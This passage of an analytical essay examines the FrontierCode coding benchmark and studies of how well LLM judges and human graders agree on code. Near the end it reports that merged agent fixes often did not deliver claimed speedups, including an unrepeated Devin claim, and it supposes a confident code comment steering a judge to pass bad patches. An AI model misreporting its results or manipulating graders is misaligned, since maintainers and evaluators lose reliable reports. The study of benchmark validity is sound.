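The narrower claim is weak evidence by itself, because any grader can reduce false positives by becoming stricter, and a grader that rejects every patch has none. FrontierCode adds many reasons to reject a patch, so its false negatives are at least as important. The Context's *FrontierCode*, a commentary on the launch, repeats the narrower claim and calls it the benchmark's real selling point if it holds up.

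Both claims come from Cognition's own analysis of agents' trajectories, the records of what the agents did. Anyone repeating that analysis would first have to decide which patches were good. That is fairly easy when a patch calculates something wrongly, but harder when it has a design fault like the one in the LOG_WARNING task, which some maintainers might accept.

Cognition concludes that FrontierCode gives the most accurate available ranking of models. Fewer grading errors would help, but the ranking's accuracy also depends on the number of tasks and whether the remaining errors affect some models more than others.

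### The first scores and version 1.1

Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning setting, averages the results, and reports the setting with the highest average. In June, it published scores for three sets of tasks: Diamond (the 50 hardest), Main (the 100 hardest), and Extended (all 150).

| | Diamond | Main | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6, the best open model | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

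GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the tokens that Opus 4.8 did.

Because each set contains the smaller one, subtraction gives approximate scores for the tasks that each larger set adds. Opus 4.8 scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, while Kimi scored about 28% and 79%. The low scores that attracted attention at the launch came from a deliberately difficult third of the benchmark.

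The Context reports two objections to these figures. Picking the best of several settings favours lucky results, particularly for models with more settings, and the scores came without error bars. A member of the team replied that a credible interval would need 50 or more runs, but extra runs would remove only part of the uncertainty. With 50 tasks and an average score of 13.4%, the choice of tasks alone could produce a margin of error of up to about 9 points either way. The Context suggests that such problems affect only small differences in rank. That seems to understate the problem for Diamond, where seven points separated the two leading models, although giving every model the same tasks makes comparisons between them more precise than the individual scores.

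About a week after the launch, the newsletter Critical Insights described a chart on which Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 31% on Diamond at its highest reasoning setting, more than twice Opus 4.8's score, and around 11.5% at its lowest. GPT-5.5 stayed between about 5% and 6% across reasoning settings, and Opus 4.8 did slightly worse at its highest setting than at the one below.

Cognition warned on 30 June that coming adjustments might slightly change the relative rankings. FrontierCode 1.1 was in use by September. According to Epoch AI, it distinguishes fair use of the internet from looking at sources that contain the solution, and a run flagged for unfair use scores zero.

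A rule like this is necessary even though Cognition keeps the prompts and rubrics private, because the repositories are public and an agent may be able to find the change that the project originally merged. Blocking the internet would prevent this, but would also stop an agent from reading documentation as a developer normally would. Allowing access means that a person or program has to classify what the agent looked up, and a mistake can give a good run a score of zero.

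Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solutions for 60% of the tasks in version 1.0 differed from what the projects had merged, so copying the original change would not always help a model.

### Version 2.0 and thoroughness

Version 2.0 followed on 27 October 2026. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories, have 43% more blocking criteria, and include security patches and performance improvements. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, in codebases that are 25% larger.

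Cognition contrasts these tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent has to build a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The task may be extremely difficult, but the agent doesn't have to guess what the user wants. The prompt lists the cases that the hidden tests cover, the features that the agent can leave out, and the required speed, which is at least 5,000 times that of the original.

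Many users of coding agents give much less detail in their prompts. They may expect an agent to know, without being told, to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and write tests that catch real bugs. In version 2.0, Cognition puts more weight on what it calls thoroughness, which covers correctness conditions that the prompt leaves out but that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the codebase.

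One example is finding and fixing every instance of a bug when the prompt mentions only one. Suppose a customer complained about the delivery fee at the shop's checkout, where the faulty comparison is `total > 50`, and the basket page uses the same comparison to estimate the fee. An agent that repairs only the checkout resolves the complaint, but the customer will now see one fee in the basket and another at the checkout.

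This criterion can conflict with the limits on scope. An agent is being thorough if it repairs the basket, but making an unwanted change if it tidies up a neighbouring function. It has to tell the difference without asking the maintainer, who already decided the scope of the job when writing the rubric.

It also resembles a problem that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where the SymPy task's hidden tests covered two failures that the issue didn't mention. OpenAI blamed the benchmark, but a patch that missed similar failures could count as defective under FrontierCode. The two positions are compatible if a careful developer could have found the extra faults in FrontierCode's tasks but not in the SymPy task. Reasonable reviewers may disagree about whether a developer could have found them in a given task.

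Cognition says it also checked the prompts, reference solutions and criteria more rigorously than before. The reference solution now differs from the project's merged version in 80% of tasks, partly because reviewers found mistakes in unusual cases. During one automatic audit, an agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. In a benchmark that used the merged code as its reference, that vulnerability would have been part of the correct answer.

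All eight models in Cognition's comparison scored lower on the new version:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
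| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points. Cognition presents this as an advantage, since a benchmark on which eight models score between 44% and 55% doesn't help much in choosing between them. But the repositories, the size of the changes and the number of blocking criteria all changed at once, and any of them could have hurt the weaker models more, so the wider gap doesn't show that thoroughness is what separates the models. Running the old tasks with the new criteria would help separate the effects of these changes.

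In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This was the highest score in Anthropic's comparison and 3.6 points above Opus 5.5's score at the October launch.

### Objections and Cognition's replies

Cognition said in June that it had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might then see them in training. It offered to evaluate any developer's model instead. But according to The Context, a team member said on the discussion site Hacker News that the tasks would become public later. The Context also argues that a benchmark built on subjective judgments especially needs outside audits, which private rubrics prevent.

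The history of SWE-bench supports both sides. Because its tasks were public, models could memorize the answers, but OpenAI, Scale AI and academic groups could also find the faulty tests. Cognition could protect most of its tasks and still allow some scrutiny by publishing a representative sample or giving an independent group access to all of them. The LOG_WARNING example is useful but shows only one task, which Cognition chose itself.

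Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. It writes the tasks and grades the answers, but it also sells Devin and trains coding models that compete in the ranking. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) opens with the new model's score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost. Even without training on the tasks, a company that knows what its rubrics reward could train a model to do those things.

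The published scores give little sign that this happened. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so comparing the two shows what the training added:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 |
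| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 |

SWE-2's gains on FrontierCode were not much larger than its gains on other benchmarks, which suggests that Cognition did not fit the model closely to its own benchmark. Cognition also published FrontierCode 2.0 even though its model fell from third to sixth place on that version. SWE-2 nearly matched Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1, but scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4 against Fable 5.1's 55.8%. Cognition included both results in its table, but put the more flattering FrontierCode result in the opening paragraph.

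The other main objection is that taste varies between projects. According to the Context, a score describes what these particular maintainers would merge into their own repositories, and other maintainers would choose different blocking criteria and weights. Cognition accepts that rubric design is subjective, but answers that maintainers define "mergeable" for their own projects, and that written reasons, trial solutions and several rounds of review keep their judgments consistent. These practices make the judgments easier to trace but not objective, according to the Context.

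Variation between projects is not necessarily a flaw. One project has a rule against using bash for shell scripts, and another may require bash. Reading and following each project's rules is a generally useful skill for an agent, even though the rules conflict. The objection is stronger for preferences that no guideline mentions. The maintainers of jsonschema reject a warning split between LOG_WARNING and std::cerr, but another project's maintainer might merge the same code and tidy it up later.

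## Do graders agree? Studies from November 2025 to November 2026

A FrontierCode rubric contains one maintainer's criteria, and a judge model grades the code on some of them. The score would mean little if another careful reviewer, or another judge, often reached a different verdict. Several studies published between November 2025 and November 2026 measured how often people agree with each other about code and how often judges agree with people. The results range from almost perfect agreement to agreement little better than chance.

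### Three graders and 52 patches

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 machine-written patches for five bugs at Google. The bugs were reported by sanitizers, tools that check running programs for faults such as reading a variable before it has a value. Every patch made the failing test pass, but that did not establish whether it was a valid fix.

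Three of the researchers acted as graders. Each read the bug reports and the reference solutions, independently wrote a rubric for every bug, and marked all 52 patches as valid or invalid. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a form of kappa for three or more graders), was only 0.31, or 0.307 in the version published in 2026. They disagreed about the causes of bugs, about unnecessary changes, and about requirements other than correct behaviour. Some had also misunderstood the code.

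They then marked the patches again with a rubric that one of the others had written:

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two graders, each with their own rubric | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| The same grader with two different rubrics | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two graders with the same rubric | 0.53 to 0.84 |

Giving a grader a different rubric changed the verdicts almost as much as replacing the grader. Much of the disagreement therefore came from what the graders were looking for rather than how they read the code.

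The three researchers discussed their disagreements and wrote a template for better rubrics. Each rubric would give the cause of the bug, a list of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new graders used rubrics based on the template to grade the same 52 patches, and Fleiss' kappa rose to 0.66.

That is a large improvement, but the test was favourable because the rubrics' writers had already graded these patches. They knew where they had disagreed and could settle those points in advance.

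Graders can also agree on a questionable rule. One sample rubric, for a C++ variable that has no starting value, requires a patch to set the value directly in the class definition. Setting it in every constructor (the code that runs when the program creates an object) would normally work too, but graders who followed the rubric would all reject it.

### A judge with a corrected rubric

The main experiment used 115 patches for 48 bugs. As before, all the patches had passed the previously failing test. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the reference solution. One developer corrected the draft, and a second checked the corrections.

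The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts (two of the bugs were later dropped), mostly by deleting material. In 31 drafts they removed unnecessary demands, such as those for extra tests or comments. In ten they loosened requirements that only a solution close to the reference could meet, a fault OpenAI also found in SWE-bench's hidden tests. Nine drafts contained factual errors, such as a wrong explanation of the bug.

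Three people graded each patch with the corrected rubric and discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the same patches. The researchers also tried giving it less help:

| What the judge received | Kappa on all 115 patches | Kappa on the 81 patches where people agreed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Draft rubric | 0.38 | 0.52 |
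| Reference solution, no rubric | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Draft rubric written without the template | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Every row used the same judge and patches, so the results are good evidence that the rubric matters. Some of the gain may come simply from giving the judge the same rules as the human graders, as in Pathak and colleagues' study of students' Java programs.

The judge's 0.75 and the 0.31 for people without a shared rubric measure different things, so they don't show that the judge is more reliable. The 0.31 measures agreement among three individuals, each with their own rubric, on every patch in the sample. The 0.75 measures a judge's agreement with a group's consensus verdict, on other patches, with a shared rubric. It also excludes the 34 patches on which people had disagreed at first, which were probably the hardest.

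The published figures imply that the judge matched the human consensus on only 19 of those 34 cases, a kappa of about 0.22. It accepted 22, while the people eventually accepted nine.

On all 115 patches, the judge's kappa with the consensus was 0.57, and the average for an individual human grader was 0.76. This comparison is fairer, though it favours the human graders, because each of them helped form the consensus.

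The judge accepted 22 invalid patches but rejected only three valid ones. Of the 52 patches it rejected, 49 were invalid, so Shi, Wei and colleagues suggest using it to discard bad patches before a person reviews the rest.

People also made mistakes when they shared a rubric. In 15 of the 34 disputed patches, they disagreed because someone had overlooked a requirement written in the rubric.

### One criterion at a time

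Google's graders gave one verdict on the whole patch. In SWE Atlas, a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and agreement is higher. Raghavendra and colleagues made three checks:

- **Different judges.** Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 graded the same responses, with 1,306 judgments on individual criteria. Kappa was between 0.74 and 0.84 for each pair of models.
- **Repeated runs.** Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about codebases five times. It gave the same mark every time on 99.2% of the 510 criteria, or all but about four.
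- **People.** On 200 gradings from all three kinds of task, kappa with human graders was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, which became the benchmark's judge.

The judge has little room for opinion because it is instructed to decide only whether the patch meets the criterion, not whether the patch is good or the criterion sensible. If a criterion says that code should move to a shared package "such as" a certain folder, the judge should accept another folder. Before grading began, the researchers removed criteria that at least two of three experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

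Even so, the judge's verdict on a whole task is less reliable than its verdict on one criterion, because small errors add up. If about half of the 200 criteria were met, a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to 94% agreement. If the judge's errors were independent, it would mark all ten or so criteria for an answer about a codebase correctly 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). Errors probably cluster on a few difficult criteria, which would raise this figure.

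### Where judges fail in agentic coding

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a harder version of this task. Their June 2026 benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, of which 1,615 involve research reports and 843 involve coding agents. Each item contains a model's output, one criterion, and a human label for whether the output meets that criterion.

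For the coding items, the judge reads the complete record of the agent's work, including its messages, commands and their results, which averages 49,400 tokens. Many criteria concern how the agent worked, for example whether it read a file before editing it. Two groups of people independently labelled the whole benchmark, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.81. The researchers settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

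The agents met 83% of the coding criteria, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 83% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, on which that judge would score 50%. It averages how often a judge passes criteria that were met and how often it fails criteria that were not.

GPT-5.4 had the best coding score, 89.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 85.0%. The two groups of people scored 94.8% and 86.2% against the final labels, an average of 90.5%, so the best judge was about as accurate as the people were on average.

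A score of 89.4% can still involve many false alarms. Suppose GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on both kinds of criteria:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion met | 624 | 74 | 698 |
| Criterion not met | 15 | 130 | 145 |

More than a third of the failures the grader reported (74 of 204) would be wrong. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.68, lower than any of SWE Atlas's figures. If some of those 74 criteria were blocking, good work would score zero.

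Peng and colleagues read the wrong verdicts and found two common mistakes. In one, the judge accepts partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole criterion. For example, one criterion required an agent to combine similar tests into one test with several inputs. GPT-5.4 marked the criterion as met because the agent had combined some of the tests, but it did not account for the ones left separate.

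In a simplified example from the paper, an agent's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal secret keys or to mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses but cites the rule. The judge is supposed to grade whether the agent kept its instructions private, but it passes the agent for protecting the key.

The other common mistake is to add a requirement. In coding, GPT-5.4 often treated an optional step as compulsory, or enforced a rule meant for a situation that never arose. Judges sometimes replaced a criterion with their own idea of good behaviour. One criterion required an agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it because the user had written in English.

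### Which code a developer prefers

Judges did much worse when they had to predict which of two pieces of code a developer would choose. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 had agreed with people in 85% of comparisons without ties, but those were general chatbot answers, and very few of the questions concerned code. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected about 500 real choices by users in each of three settings:

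- **Autocompletion:** two suggestions for the next piece of code, shown in the developer's editor.
- **Chat:** two chatbot answers that contain code.
- **Edits:** two rewritten versions of code that the developer had selected.

Thirteen judges saw the same context and had to choose one option from each pair. The researchers' method, TRACE, shows each pair in both orders. One accuracy figure leaves out pairs on which the judge reversed its verdict when the order changed, and the other apparently counts them as wrong.

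| Setting | Best judge, reversed verdicts left out | Best judge, all pairs | Majority of human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocompletion | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 57.6% | 70.0% |
| Edits | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the best judges beat chance by 6 to 18 percentage points on the more generous measure. These figures come from the paper's final version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and differ from those in an earlier preprint. The judges included two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models may do better.

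People also had trouble predicting another person's choice. The human figures come from only 30 examples per setting, so the 66.7% for edits is 20 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 81%. A developer's choice may depend on a team's habits or on what the developer planned to write next, and the judge may not see either.

But some of the differences were systematic. The researchers listed qualities on which two answers can differ, such as clarity or error handling, and used GPT-5.1 to mark which answer in each pair had more of each. They then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each quality influenced the people and the judges. Eight qualities had significantly different weights for the two groups.

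In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while people preferred shorter ones. Judges also gave too little weight to details specific to the user's problem. In autocompletion, they gave more weight than developers did to whether the code did what it was meant to do, and less to whether it was explicit. In one example, a developer chose a function that set its first value on a separate line. Eight judges gave the same verdict regardless of which version came first, and five of them preferred the other version, which had a more compact loop.

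The judges aren't necessarily wrong in that case. If an eval is meant to measure whether code works, its designer may want a judge that gives more weight to function than developers do when they accept a suggestion. The preference for long explanations is harder to defend, because the judges had instructions in their prompt not to let length influence them.

### Teaching a judge to grade like a person

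In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) tried to make a judge's scores agree more closely with people's by rewriting the score definitions. Their November 2026 benchmark, which is unrelated to TRACE, reconstructs 129 tasks from real sessions with coding agents. The finished work scores 0, 1 or 2 on each of eleven aspects, including whether the program runs, how readable the code is, and how well the interface works.

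The researchers developed the definitions on 56 pieces of work, in two stages. First, two people graded every piece independently, and the researchers revised the definitions wherever the scores or reasons showed an ambiguity. They repeated this until they considered the agreement high enough. A third person then read both sets of scores and reasons, inspected the work, and set the final scores.

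In the second stage, the judge received the same definitions, but its scores did not match the final human scores well enough. Over several rounds, the researchers added instructions about what evidence to inspect, how serious a fault must be to lower the score, and which aspect the fault belongs to. They left the human scores unchanged. The judge could also use evidence from running the program. It graded each piece of work three times, and the researchers rounded the average.

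| Agreement with the final scores | Judge | Average of the two people |
|---|---|---|
| Both give 0, or both give more than 0 | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Scores differ by at most one point | 97.5% | 95.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Good results are easy to get in the first two rows, where the judge looks as good as a person. A grader that gave everything a 1 would never be more than one point off. If little of the work deserved a 0, a grader that never gave a 0 would also do well in the first row.

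Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. On robustness, for example, the judge was never more than one point off, but its kappa was 0.000, which is what a grader gets by giving every piece of work the same score. On whether the program runs, the judge's kappa was 0.29, compared with 0.76 for people. On architecture, the judge's kappa of 0.39 was close to the 0.40 for people.

The people had an advantage because the third grader had seen their scores before setting the final ones. Comparing the graders directly removes this advantage. The two people had an average kappa of 0.34 with each other, while the judge averaged 0.14 with them. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions using these same 56 pieces of work, so its agreement on new work could be lower.

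Shi, Jie and colleagues conclude that the judge can partly replace human graders. The figures may support this conclusion for architecture, or for separating unusable work from the rest, but not for most of the eleven aspects. The judge's scores had moved closer to the human scores but still did not match them.

### Effects of order, wording and number of questions

Models still showed the bias towards an answer's position that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023. The two accuracy figures in TRACE imply that Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its verdict on about 18% of the autocompletion pairs and 28% of the edits when the order of the answers changed. GPT-5 did so on about 14% and 24%.

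Training a model specifically to judge didn't solve the problem. Atla Selene 1, which was trained to evaluate other models, had the best chat score, 67.4%, when the researchers left out reversed verdicts. But it scored 24.4% on all pairs, which implies that it reversed nearly two thirds of its verdicts.

Grading a single patch against a yes-or-no criterion avoids this problem because there is no second answer to compare. But a judge can still be too strict or too lenient, and which one may depend on the kind of work. On RuVerBench's coding items, GPT-5.4 was strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and accepted near matches, while Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting.

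The wording of the prompt also affects scores. On a fifth of the benchmark, Peng and colleagues told judges to pass a coding criterion only if the agent had met it explicitly and completely. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

RuVerBench also tested putting several criteria in one prompt to save money. With four or five coding criteria, every model tested did worse, often by more than ten points. Pathak and colleagues had found the opposite on students' exam answers, where a judge agreed much better with people when it saw the whole rubric at once. An exam answer is short, and seeing the rest of the rubric helps show how much each mark requires. In RuVerBench, the judge has to search a long record for different evidence on each criterion. The best setup seems to depend on the material, so designers need to test a judge on the kind of work they plan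 to grade.

### Why the results differ

Here are the main figures, converted to kappa where necessary. For TRACE, the conversion assumes that either answer is equally likely to be the developer's choice.

| | What the grader decides | People with people | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Whether a response meets one criterion | – | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| Peng and colleagues | Whether an agent's long record meets one criterion | 0.81, including research reports | about 0.68 for the best judge |
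| Shi, Wei and colleagues | Whether a patch is valid, with a shared rubric | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Shi, Jie and colleagues | A score from 0 to 2 for each aspect | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Mittal and colleagues | Which of two answers a developer chose | about 0.33 to 0.67 | about 0.12 to 0.36 |

The 0.60 for Google's graders is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The rows also differ in code, judges and methods, so small differences between their scores mean little. But judges generally did best on the questions that people found easy to agree on.

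Those questions were narrow and factual. A grader can tell whether a patch removed an old function by reading the patch. An overall preference combines several such answers, with no rule for how much each one counts. Two graders could agree that one patch has clearer names and another handles more errors, yet still choose different patches. A rubric sets how much each answer counts before grading starts, which makes agreement easier.

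Dividing a judgment into parts doesn't help if the parts are still vague. In *Trace2Eval*, the two human graders had a kappa of 0.62 on whether the program ran but 0.000 on readability. Both aspects had written definitions for every score, but readability still depended much more on opinion.

The selection of criteria also raised some of the agreement figures. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on personal preference or that nobody could check from the evidence, and SWE Atlas's experts removed ambiguous ones. FrontierCode's judges mostly answer questions about readability and design, so they may agree with maintainers less often than SWE Atlas's figures suggest, unless the maintainers wrote those questions very precisely.

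### When judges make the same mistake

Shared errors can also raise the agreement between judges, and RuVerBench's results make it possible to estimate by how much.

In RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues compared the errors that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 made when grading coding tasks. On average, two models shared 20.6% of their errors, which the researchers call surprisingly low. Most errors were not shared, so a second judge from another developer could catch many of them. The overlap was still higher than chance would produce.

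Suppose each of two judges is wrong on 13% of the criteria, roughly the average for these three models. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 1.7% of the criteria. At least one would be wrong on 24.3%, so the overlap would be about 7%. An overlap of 20.6% means that both are wrong on about 4.4%. The effect on their agreement is:

| | Independent errors | 20.6% overlap |
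|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| Both wrong | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Total agreement | 77.4% | 82.9% |

Agreement rises by more than five points, although each judge is still right on exactly 87% of the criteria.

Repeating the same judge has a similar limit. If a judge has a probability p of marking a criterion correctly and votes three times, the majority is right with a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

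Voting raises accuracy on a criterion the grader usually judges correctly, from p = 0.8 to about 0.90, but lowers it on one the grader usually gets wrong, from p = 0.3 to about 0.22.

On about a fifth of the criteria for RuVerBench's coding items, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right. A single vote was correct on 10.5% of these criteria, and a majority of nine votes was never correct. The model's overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. Most other models improved by a few points with more votes, and most of that gain came from the first three to five.

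For the same reason, SWE Atlas's 99.2% consistency in repeated runs is weak evidence that the marks were right. The comparison with human graders is better evidence.

One example in SWE Atlas's grading prompt shows how judges could all make the same mistake. The criterion reads "Does NOT introduce a new dependency on `unsafe` Rust code", where "unsafe" marks code that avoids some of the language's safety checks. Under the prompt's instructions, a judge should answer yes if the patch does introduce unsafe code, and the scoring program later reverses the answer. Judges that read the criterion literally would all answer yes for patches without unsafe code, and the program would fail those patches. Comparing the judges only with each other would not reveal this mistake, but the high agreement between Scale's judges and people suggests that the judges mostly avoided it.

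## What a rubric score can be taken to show

When Cognition launched FrontierCode, it claimed that "any PR [pull request] that satisfies these standards would actually be approved". If so, the pass rate shows how often maintainers would accept a model's work. Agreement between graders can't establish that Cognition's claim is true, because the criteria may leave out something important.

Bean and colleagues divide validity into several kinds, using terms from psychological testing. Content validity is whether an eval covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. Predictive validity is whether the score predicts performance in real settings. An eval's scores should also correlate with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and correlate less with measures of different abilities (discriminant validity).

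### What the criteria cover

In Bean and colleagues' review, 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Mergeable" has a fairly clear meaning within one project, since the maintainer decides. But it combines several qualities, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite separately.

FrontierCode's score and pass rate each combine all six aspects of its rubrics. Two models could both score 45%, one because it often writes faulty code and the other because it edits too many files. A company that reviews every patch by hand might accept the second problem but not the first. Cognition could publish a result for each aspect without revealing any tasks.

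All six aspects concern the patch itself. A maintainer also reads the pull request's description, asks questions about it, and considers who will look after the code later. Leaving these out matters little if the score is meant to show that the code is good enough, but it matters more if the score is meant to predict whether the maintainer will merge the patch.

The choice of tasks also limits what the score means. The Main score that Epoch AI reports for version 1.1 covers the 100 hardest of 150 hand-picked tasks, so a score of 50% doesn't mean a model can handle half of a project's ordinary requests. These tasks can still be useful for comparing models.

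### How errors add up over blocking criteria

A patch has to meet every blocking criterion, so one wrong verdict can reduce a good patch's score to zero. Suppose a grader judges each blocking criterion correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent. A patch that meets all n blocking criteria then passes with probability 0.97ⁿ. A patch that fails one of them passes only if the grader misses that failure and judges the other n − 1 correctly, which has probability 0.03 × 0.97ⁿ⁻¹.

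| Blocking criteria | Sound patches that pass | Patches with one blocking fault that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 86% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.3% |
| 14 | 65% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 54% | 1.7% |

The rule is good at keeping out bad patches but rejects many sound ones. Version 2.0 of FrontierCode has 43% more blocking criteria, so a task that had 10 would now have about 14. With this grader, the pass rate for sound patches would fall from 74% to 65% even if the models' work stayed the same. A perfect model would pass only 65% of the time, so a leading score of 45.5% could leave less room for improvement than it seems.

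The real error rate is probably lower, because tests and commands settle many of the blocking criteria and normally give the same result every time. If a judge model decides only three of the ten criteria and the other seven are always graded correctly, 91% of sound patches pass. But a judge can also be much less accurate than 97%. The best judge on RuVerBench's coding criteria achieved 89.4%, and at that accuracy only a third of sound patches would pass if it judged all ten. Some mistakes are obvious, as in Shi, Wei and colleagues' study of patches at Google, where the judge cited compilation errors against five patches that had already passed their tests.

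Correlated errors change these figures, and the effect depends on where the errors cluster. Suppose the judge gets half of the criteria wrong on 5% of patches, perhaps because they are very long, and only about 0.5% of the criteria wrong on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 97%, but sound patches now clear ten criteria 90% of the time and 14 criteria 88% of the time, because many of the errors fall on patches that another error would have failed anyway. If all the errors fell on the same 3% of patches, 97% of sound patches would pass regardless of the number of criteria.

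Errors can also cluster on particular criteria. Suppose 3% of blocking criteria are so badly worded that the judge always fails sound patches on them. If these criteria are scattered at random, 26% of tasks with ten criteria contain at least one. Sound patches still pass 74% of the time on average, but they fail on the same tasks in every run. Running each model five times, as Cognition does, would average out independent errors but not these.

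Correlated errors can also cause a judge to pass bad patches. If the judge's errors were independent, a patch with three blocking faults would pass less than once in 30,000 attempts. But if a confident comment in the code leads the judge to pass every rubric item on 3% of patches, the same patch would pass three times in 100.

Cognition could measure the combined effect directly. It already has reference solutions and valid alternatives, so it could grade these repeatedly and publish how often they score zero.

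### A reference solution that the project never merged

In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. The rubric's standard is therefore separate from the project's past decision. A patch identical to the merged one might fail, and a passing patch might be better than anything the maintainers accepted at the time.

The rubric may still reflect what maintainers want. Maintainers wrote the criteria and could correct mistakes they had noticed since the merge. When a task combines several pull requests, the reference solution has to differ from each of them. The original change may also differ so little from the reference solution that it still meets every blocking criterion.

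Grading the original changes with the rubrics would show how much stricter the new standard is. If many of them scored zero, the pass rate would understate how often the maintainers would merge a model's patch in practice. A maintainer set the rubric's standard after more than 40 hours of work on the task, and few real pull requests have to meet such a standard.

The requirements written into a rubric can greatly affect the results. In Shi, Wei and colleagues' larger sample, the judge rejected 219 (43.5%) of the 504 patches that passed the tests that reproduced a bug. About 61% of those rejections were for breaking a requirement stated in the rubric. Whether these patches were bad depends mostly on whether the requirements were sensible.

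### Evidence from real merges and real use

No published study seems to have compared rubric scores with maintainers' decisions on the same patches. The closest is METR's study, which compared maintainers' decisions with test results. A similar study could give maintainers patches with a range of rubric scores, without telling them the scores or involving anyone who wrote the rubrics. Even if Cognition's claim were true, the maintainers would probably reject some patches that passed. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches their projects had already merged, so a similar rate would support the claim.

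Merges on GitHub are a less reliable standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 attempts by coding agents to make software faster, in 582 repositories. Projects merged 57% of the fixes they had ruled on. The merge rate rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the repository, and from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests the repository had previously merged. The researchers found no such difference by kind of fix, tests or measurements.

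They also ran 30 of the merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. In one merged fix outside this check, Devin reported cutting a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged it 1.1 hours after submission, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. A rubric score that predicted merges perfectly would therefore partly measure an agent's reputation and might not show whether its code works as claimed.

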